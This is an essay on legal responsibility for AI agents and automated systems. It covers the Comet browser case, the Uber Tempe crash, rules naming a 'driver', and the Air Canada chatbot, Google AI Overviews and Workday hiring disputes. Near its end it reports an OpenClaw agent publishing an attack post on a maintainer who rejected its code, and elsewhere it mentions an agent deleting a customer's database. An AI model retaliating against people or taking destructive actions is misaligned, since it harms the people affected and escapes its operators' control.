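The user's absence probably matters less, since American law already binds people to the orders their electronic agents place. But a single request is not much direction for an assistant that checks prices every night for a year. Such an assistant is a persistent agent, because its instructions and saved login carry over from one run to the next. A court would have to decide whether a request typed in January means the user is still directing the assistant in November.

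### What users take on

The ruling takes a powerful legal threat away from Amazon. Under Judge Chesney's reasoning, a website could send a vendor a letter telling it to stop accessing customers' accounts, then treat any further access as a violation of hacking law. Perplexity can now ignore such a letter with much less risk, as long as its servers do not contact the website, and users can choose an assistant that Amazon has not approved.

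In a footnote, the judges wrote that their decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". They had decided that the user is the one who accesses the store, and the user has agreed to those terms. Constantin reports that Amazon then blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store saw a popup warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions customers had agreed to.

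Amazon also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use the details without seeing them, because they are in secure storage. If the storage and the browser are on Meta's computers, Muse is closer to the overnight example than to Comet, and Amazon might have a case under the CFAA.

Contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray's lawyers point out that after its success in the Ninth Circuit, hiQ lost to LinkedIn on breach of the user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon might also sue a vendor for interfering with Amazon's contracts with its customers. An individual customer is more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Losing the account is still a real penalty for someone who depends on it, and the cause may have been a series of clicks chosen on Perplexity's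 servers.

Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users instead. Such claims seem unlikely to succeed against someone with a valid login, given how reluctant the judges were to make users into criminals. The risk would be greater for someone whose account Amazon has closed and who sends the Assistant back in through a friend's account.

Users may also have to pay for the Assistant's mistakes. If it orders 100 packs of batteries when the user asked for ten, the general rule for electronic agents would make the user responsible for the order. Amazon might accept a return, but otherwise the user would have to try to recover the money from Perplexity.

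## Robots: who counts as the driver of a self-driving car

The Ninth Circuit could call Comet's Assistant a tool because a user had sent it into Amazon's store. That answer is harder to give under traffic law, which assigns duties to a driver, such as stopping at red lights and looking out for pedestrians. A passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver) can't perform them, so legislators and regulators have had to say who or what the driver is. The first death involving a self-driving car, however, happened with somebody in the driver's seat.

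### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about ten at night when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber was using the car to test its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system interpreted its sensor data:

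| Seconds before impact | Herzberg classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternately | along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | none, but partly in the car's lane |
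| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system did not use its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system registered an emergency and took no action for one second. Uber's engineers had added this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.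 Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. In the last three minutes she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat. In either case she was not watching the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

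Uber had made that lapse more likely and more dangerous. Until late 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Uber seldom checked the videos of its operators, but in less than a year it had caught 18 of them using their phones. When Uber's system was driving, it also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the car's speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

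Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor for Yavapai County, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no reasons. WAMC (2019) reported that Polk had taken the case because prosecutors in Tempe's own county had a potential conflict of interest.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, "it was not a question of if but when".

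The NTSB identified Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, so this ranking is not a verdict on fault. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

### Nobody in control

Fourteen years before the crash, the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias predicted in *The responsibility gap* that machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. He sums up the usual conditions for blame, knowledge and freedom to choose, as control. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions. If someone burns down a house while using a candle normally, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

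Machines that learn while in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own program. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The user did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed since it left the factory in ways nobody could predict. The lift acts on stored state, as the backup script does with its log, but nobody can read the lift's state. Matthias thinks the problem is worse for what he calls autonomous agents, from web-indexing programs to robotic pets, because they act where their makers can't see them. He also thinks society can't do without such machines and so must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

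The Tempe crash is a poor example of a case in which nobody had control, because several people had some control over what happened to Herzberg. Uber's whole fleet of these Volvos ran the same version of the software, and engineers had chosen several of the features that mattered most. They had decided that a new classification would erase an object's history, and that the car would wait one second before braking. The company also knew that the situation would arise, because its operators routinely met jaywalkers and trained with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

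Matthias's argument has weaknesses even for machines that keep learning while in use. He mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, but a victim can be compensated even if no one is to blame. Uber paid Herzberg's family without a court deciding who was at fault for the crash.

He also asks for too much foresight. He considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict how often its lifts will go wrong, and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against any particular error. But we often blame people for harm they could foresee only in general. Someone who drives with worn brakes doesn't know which corner will be dangerous. In Johnson's landmine example, too, whoever laid the mine didn't know which child would step on it.

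The claim that society has no choice is also doubtful. A tower could run its lifts on fixed programs if its tenants accepted longer waits. Uber could have kept two people in each car and driven more slowly, as it did when it resumed testing in December 2018 with a limit of 25 mph.

Some cases of the kind Matthias describes would remain. A company might test a learning system thoroughly, supervise it well and warn everyone of its limits, and the system might still make a mistake that no one could have anticipated. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in such a case. Matthias's example of a Mars rover that falls into a hole through nobody's fault suggests that this is tolerable, because society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. His later proposals were more practical. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) suggested five criteria for holding machines responsible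 in a purely legal sense. By 2023 he was arguing that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, according to The Irish Times (2023). His complaint by then was that powerful companies escape responsibility, which is closer to what happened in Arizona.

### The nearest human

The opposite worry is that someone will be blamed even if they had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the people who built and managed it.

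One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the readings the operators had were misleading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Less attention went to the managers, who had known about the clogged filters that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running.

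Vasquez fits this description only partly. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for not looking. But people do this kind of job badly. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A company that gives someone this task, removes the colleague beside them and rarely checks the video should expect some operators to stop paying attention. It was unfair that only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

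### Naming a driver

Governments have tried several ways of filling the driver's place in traffic law:

| Rule | Who or what it names | Who bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| US federal letter to Google, 2016 | the driving system, as driver | not covered |
| Michigan, 2016 | the driving system, as driver or operator | the manufacturer, for some ride services |
| Texas, 2017 | the system's owner, as operator | the owner, for traffic violations |
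| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | an "authorised self-driving entity" | that entity, with insurers paying victims first |
| California, since July 2026 | the manufacturer, as recipient of a notice | the manufacturer, through its permit |

The 2016 letter came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles. Google was planning a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and many of the standards mention a driver. NHTSA agreed to read "driver" as the self-driving system, since no person in the car could drive it. This solved some problems of wording, but one standard required a brake that the driver operates by foot, and NHTSA would have had to change that rule to accommodate the system. The letter defined "driver" for a set of technical standards, much as the HTTP standard defines "user agent", and did not make the system liable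 for anything.

Michigan's law goes further by treating an engaged driving system as the driver when deciding whether a car has obeyed traffic law. A passenger asleep in the back therefore can't be accused of careless driving. But if the car runs a red light, the system has no money and no licence to lose, so someone else has to pay. For ride services that manufacturers run under a special state scheme, a separate Michigan rule makes the manufacturer assume liability when the system is at fault.

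Texas names the owner of the driving system as the operator, even if the owner is nowhere near the car. This applies only to compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so it does not settle who compensates an injured person. The rule works well for a robotaxi company that owns both its cars and its software. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymo robotaxis in Austin blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting. There was little doubt about which company to call. The rule would be harder to apply to a family car whose buyer owns the vehicle but only licenses the software.

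The British law deals with both Matthias's worry and Elish's. A car can count as self-driving only if a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, so the regulator always has someone to sanction. The person who could take the controls, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself but still has ordinary duties such as keeping it insured. If the car injures someone, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay first and lets it recover the money later from whoever was at fault. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

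The immunity would not have helped Vasquez. Under the Act, a car is not driving itself if a person has to monitor it in order to step in immediately. That was her job, so she would still have been the driver. The immunity also ends if the car asks the user to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed, so how well it protects users depends heavily on how long they are given. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in Tempe, would not give anyone enough time to respond.

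### California's notices

Police in California could previously ticket driverless cars for parking violations but not for bad driving, because the law on moving violations applied to human drivers. According to AutoSpies (2026), an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not cite anyone. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which does not identify anyone as the driver. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the Miami Herald that the notice goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

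Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice of noncompliance in the car with the registration and insurance papers and can tell the car's remote operator about it. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was putting people in danger. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

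A notice carries no fine, and the car site Wheelfront complains that it lacks the "financial sting that keeps human drivers honest". Waymo's parking record suggests that small fines would have little effect. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026. Waymo paid $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. A larger fleet may explain some of the increase, but the fines evidently did not prevent it. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo was filmed in November driving around the city with a parking ticket still on its windshield.

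Permits give the DMV much more leverage. Until April 2026 its only options were to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and it had acted against two companies. One was Cruise, which General Motors owned. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, and Cruise was punished partly for the explanation it gave.

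The new rules also let the DMV cut a company's fleet or restrict its hours, areas and types of road. The DMV used this power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that earlier corrective actions had not kept the cars out of construction zones. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and said it was working with the state to resume freeway trips.

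The notices probably deserve little credit for the ban. A driver's video of the highway patrol incident was already popular online, so the DMV would probably have heard about it anyway. The notices are more useful for small violations that nobody films, since they give the DMV a record of problems before someone is hurt. California will also still use fines. Under another new rule, robotaxi companies will face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

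### One car and many copies

All these rules are easier to apply because a car is a single object, in one place at a time, with a number plate that leads to a registered owner. A California notice records the plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself, so there is usually no dispute about which car was involved. By contrast, PocketOS could show that a request with its token had deleted the database, but the token identified only the customer's account.

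The car's body is less helpful for deciding what to fix. A ticket is about something that happened on one trip, or run, but the software, maps and settings belong to a configuration that the company loads into many cars. Towing the three Waymos from Highway 101 would not have changed how the rest of the fleet handled construction zones, which is why the DMV restricted all of the company's cars. Uber likewise stopped testing in every city the day after Herzberg's death, although only one car had hit her.

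Software that runs outside cars also exists in many copies, which raises the same problem, and these copies often have no physical body or registered owner. A user can start the software on a rented server, copy it to another and delete the original, and there is no vehicle in which an officer could leave a notice. Some people now propose registers to identify software agents, as number plates identify cars.

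## Customer chatbots and hiring software: Air Canada and Workday

In the next two disputes, everyone knew whose software it was, so a register of software agents would not have helped. Air Canada ran a chatbot on its own website. Workday, which makes personnel software, supplied the systems employers used to receive job applications. The parties disagreed about whether the company was liable for what its software did. Air Canada used the word "agent" in trying to avoid liability, while the plaintiff in the Workday case used it to extend liability to Workday.

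### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page on the site that ruled out applications after the trip.

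Moffatt bought flights there and back and applied for the refund within a week. The following February, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline made four main arguments:

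- Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could not claim the discount afterwards.
- The correct information was elsewhere on the website.
- The airline's tariff, its standard terms, protected it.
- The airline was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot".

The last argument made the case famous. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada had not explained the argument, but that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier attributes those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's interpretation.

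A company is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers on its behalf, so if Air Canada used "agents" in the legal sense, calling the chatbot an agent should have helped Moffatt. The airline may have been thinking of a clause, long included in airline tickets, that no "agent, servant or representative" has authority to change the contract. That would mean the chatbot could not extend the deadline. But Air Canada never gave Rivers the relevant part of its tariff, so he could not consider any defence based on it.

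Rivers answered that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. He then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that harm people who reasonably rely on them. He found that the airline owed its customer reasonable care and had not taken enough to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another, and would not have flown at the last minute knowing the ticket would be full price.

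Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $670.88, but Rivers made two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. The airline provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the misleading answer in advance. Rivers also did not hold that a company is liable for every false statement its chatbot produces. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have a better defence, because that defence would be based on its own conduct.

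### The defence that California abolished

California has since banned the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

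The first version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), contained the ban but did not list permitted defences. Unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*. In September 2025 the state senate amended the bill to clarify what defendants could still argue. The final law lets them raise every other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

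Suppose a Californian airline's chatbot invents a refund policy and a customer sues. The airline can't say that the chatbot acted on its own, but it could still argue that:

- the customer would have bought the ticket anyway
- nobody could have foreseen that a well-tested chatbot would invent a policy
- the supplier had changed the model without telling the airline

The argument about foresight could bring back much of the old defence, because "the AI acted autonomously" and "we could not have predicted this" will often describe the same event. However, the second claim is about what people at the company knew, so the customer's lawyers can test it by asking for test results and earlier complaints.

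AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to sue, so the customer still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as the airline's carelessness. If a company had taken reasonable care, Matthias's responsibility gap might remain, at least where the law requires fault. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads AB 316 as rejecting the idea that a system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability, and thinks the usual rules on defective products and failures to warn may matter a good deal in such cases. If a car rental customer sued Railway in California over PocketOS's lost database, Railway could not blame a "rogue" AI, but it could still point to the token that PocketOS had left in a file.

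### Google's own statements

When a publishing house sued Google in Munich, Google had a better argument than Air Canada, because its software was summarising other people's websites. Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a language model writes in answer to a search. In January 2026, a search for the publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an Overview that began "Yes". According to the Overview, the publisher was known for dubious business practices and had links to companies that trapped people in subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publisher.

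The publisher complained on 2 February. Three weeks later Google asked for more information, and the publisher went to court. Google argued that it was only displaying information from others. Under German case law, a search engine does not have to check the pages it links to until someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google added that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

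The regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled mostly for the publisher on 28 May. The judges held that the Overviews were Google's own statements, because the model had summarised the results in its own words and structure and had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They also reasoned that Google had chosen to offer the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. They compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, for which the newspaper is responsible even if a more careful reader would find the truth inside. They added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

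They also worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The publisher could not make the linked websites withdraw a claim they had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false statement that took some research to disprove could stay online.

The publisher won an injunction but no damages, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. Good testing might have been a defence for Air Canada, but it would not have helped Google, because this kind of injunction does not depend on fault. The disputed text had disappeared by the time of the ruling, because Overviews change from one search to the next. The judges still saw a risk that it would return, since Google could not rule that out. They were therefore considering the lasting system as well as the particular runs that had produced the text.

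The judges accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of opinion, but gave it little weight because an algorithm had produced the text and nobody at Google had formed the opinion. Security Management, a trade magazine, therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the judges gave AI statements no free speech protection. An Overview can be Google's statement without being its opinion, because a company can be responsible for publishing a claim that nobody there believes.

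Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this kind of liability and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court hearing a trademark and unfair competition case declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements. The judges thought users understand them as summaries of other websites, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Munich view is more convincing when the model adds a claim that none of its sources makes, as it did with the publisher, than when an Overview accurately summarises a false page.

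### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley relied on the word "agent" in his discrimination case against Workday, which makes hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software, without getting one. He applied for one of them at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1.50 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

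The federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday replied that it was just a software vendor. Mobley had three theories of why the laws covered Workday: it was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer" with power over people's access to jobs elsewhere. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported all three, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

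On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss *Mobley v. Workday*. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling decided only whether Mobley's case could proceed.

Judge Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. By law, such an agency "procures" workers, which means it finds candidates for employers or jobs for candidates. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday became involved only when he applied. Judge Lin did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer, because she accepted that it could be an agent.

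Judge Lin started from the statutes, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Other federal courts had held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to that company. In one of those cases, a benefits administrator had used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men than for women. Deciding whom to reject is a traditional function of an employer, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to Workday's tools. Judge Lin thought it made no difference whether the vendor used software or people to read résumés.

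Not every software supplier would be an agent under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in choosing whom to hire, because the employer supplied the rule. Nor does a company whose email service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly went beyond applying the employer's criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

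Judge Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer who did not know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor was not covered either, nobody would be liable. The Munich judges had a similar worry, and it is reasonable in both cases. It would be very strange to read the law as excluding the vendor, since the vendor is the only party in her example that meant to discriminate.

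She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His disparate impact claims survived. These concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent, so Mobley does not have to show that either Workday or its software intended to discriminate.

### What kind of agent?

Judge Lin's use of "agent" does not quite match ordinary agency law, in which an agent acts under the principal's control. She noted that Workday's customers did not seem to have tight control over its tools, and treated this as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. In *Batzel*, the defamation case, a lack of control meant that there was no agency. Judge Lin uses "agent" to mean something closer to someone who has taken over part of an employer's job. This is a sensible reading of anti-discrimination laws,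 which courts interpret broadly to protect workers, but it does not mean that Workday could sign contracts for its customers or owes them an agent's loyalty.

The boundary will be hard to draw for general-purpose software. Suppose the law firm is hiring a lawyer, and the office manager pastes 50 résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot has as much influence on the choice as Workday's tools allegedly have. But its maker may not know that anyone is using it for hiring, whereas Workday's website advertised that its software could move candidates forward or "disposition" them automatically. Calling the chatbot's maker the law firm's agent seems hard to justify unless the maker has offered the product for use in hiring.

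Air Canada's argument, at least as Rivers understood it, treated the software as an actor in its own right, which would have left Moffatt with nobody to collect damages from. Mobley's claim does not require the software to be an actor, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company that could pay damages. Workday's liability would not release the employers, who cannot avoid discrimination law by delegating their decisions. Since October 2026, Connecticut has said explicitly that using AI is no defence for employers, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

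Schneier proposes a simpler rule, that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and the law should treat them that way. This gives the right result for Moffatt, but taken literally it could help companies, because a company can dispute whether a real agent had authority. Air Canada could have argued that its chatbot had no authority to change the fare rules, and Moffatt would have had to show that the chatbot appeared to have that authority. Rivers avoided that argument by treating the chatbot as part of the website.

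Schneier's rule also focuses on whoever deploys the software. In hiring, that is the employer, who may know little about how a screening tool treats older applicants. The vendor can usually find out more easily, because it built the tool and can compare results across many customers. The Ninth Circuit did attribute the Comet browser's clicks to the user rather than the browser's vendor, but it was interpreting a criminal law, which courts read narrowly.

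### Fifteen thousand applicants

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people with similar claims can choose to join. Mobley had proposed a group of applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's platform since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

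Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Judge Lin found that the use of its AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" people was enough of a common policy for the collective action to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard at this stage was low. Each score comes from a separate run for one applicant and one job, so a collective action makes sense only if something lasting connects the runs.

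Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure presumably includes many applications that a recruiter read and rejected without AI.

More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that claims under Californian law are also going ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state. The plaintiffs now want the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed certification and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

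Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the lawsuit concerns three features from two companies, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit.

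The last point could seriously damage the plaintiffs' case. By Workday's count, their declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, most of those employers had not delegated anything to the disputed tools, so Workday can't have been their agent under Judge Lin's theory. The plaintiffs' statistics are also a problem, because the data they obtained from Workday does not include applicants' ages and their expert did not analyse age.

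Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature. But most job applications end that way. A tool could make rejection considerably more likely for older people without producing any new kind of outcome, and statements from people who have joined a lawsuit won't show whether it did.

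In 2024 Judge Lin inferred from Mobley's rejection at 1.50 in the morning that a computer had probably made the decision. This helps Mobley less than it first appears, because an employer can set a fixed rule, such as turning down anyone without a required licence, and the software will apply it at any hour. A vendor whose software applied such a rule would have much the same role as the maker of the spreadsheet.

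## Agents that keep a memory between runs: the OpenClaw agent and a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a long attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. Unlike Moffatt and Mobley, who knew which companies to hold responsible, Shambaugh did not know whom to complain to. The agent was persistent, meaning that stored files carried its instructions and notes from each run to the next, and it kept working for days with little human supervision.

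### One fact in three runs

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program with which people run an AI agent on their own computer and send it messages through ordinary chat apps. One part of OpenClaw, the Gateway, runs all the time and connects the chat apps, the agent's tools and an outside language model, according to UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine*, an explainer from the United Nations University. The model itself works in separate runs, using the same kind of tool loop as PocketOS's agent, and each run ends. Only what is on disk lasts:

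- SOUL.md: a description of the agent's personality and values
- MEMORY.md: facts and decisions to keep for the long term
- daily notes: one file for each date
- HEARTBEAT.md: a checklist for the runs that a timer starts, by default every 30 minutes
- credentials: the logins and tokens that give every run the same accounts

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* adds that "there is no hidden state". Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw puts some files directly into the text the model receives, and that a standing instruction in that text leads the model to open others. During a run, the model can change these files, including the one that describes its own personality, with an ordinary command.

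Suppose the law firm puts an OpenClaw agent in charge of its backups, and each run starts without the text of earlier conversations.

1. On Monday morning, the office manager tells the agent not to use the red backup drive until a new cable arrives on Thursday. The model adds a line about this to Monday's notes, and the run ends.
2. At two on Tuesday morning, a timer starts a new run. The model reads the notes for that day and the day before, finds the line and uses the blue drive. It also copies the point into MEMORY.md, shortened to "Don't use the red drive."
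3. At two on Friday morning, another run starts. It doesn't read Monday's notes, which are too old, but it does read MEMORY.md. It avoids the red drive, although the new cable arrived the day before.

The two-day limit on notes comes from OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), the documentation from the week before the attack on Shambaugh. Nobody at the firm decided to stop using the red drive permanently. Tuesday's run left the time limit out of the note, and later runs had only that shorter note. OpenClaw now advises users to record when such a note expires. It also warns that memory "does not enforce policy", so if the agent had to stay off the red drive, the manager would do better to unplug the drive.

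In OpenClaw, the model often receives earlier messages as well as the agent's files, because the timer continues an existing conversation by default. The timer can also be set to start each run afresh, mainly to save money.

### A refused contribution

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project had listed a small possible speed improvement as a "Good first issue". An agent using the account crabby-rathbun submitted code for it on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026).

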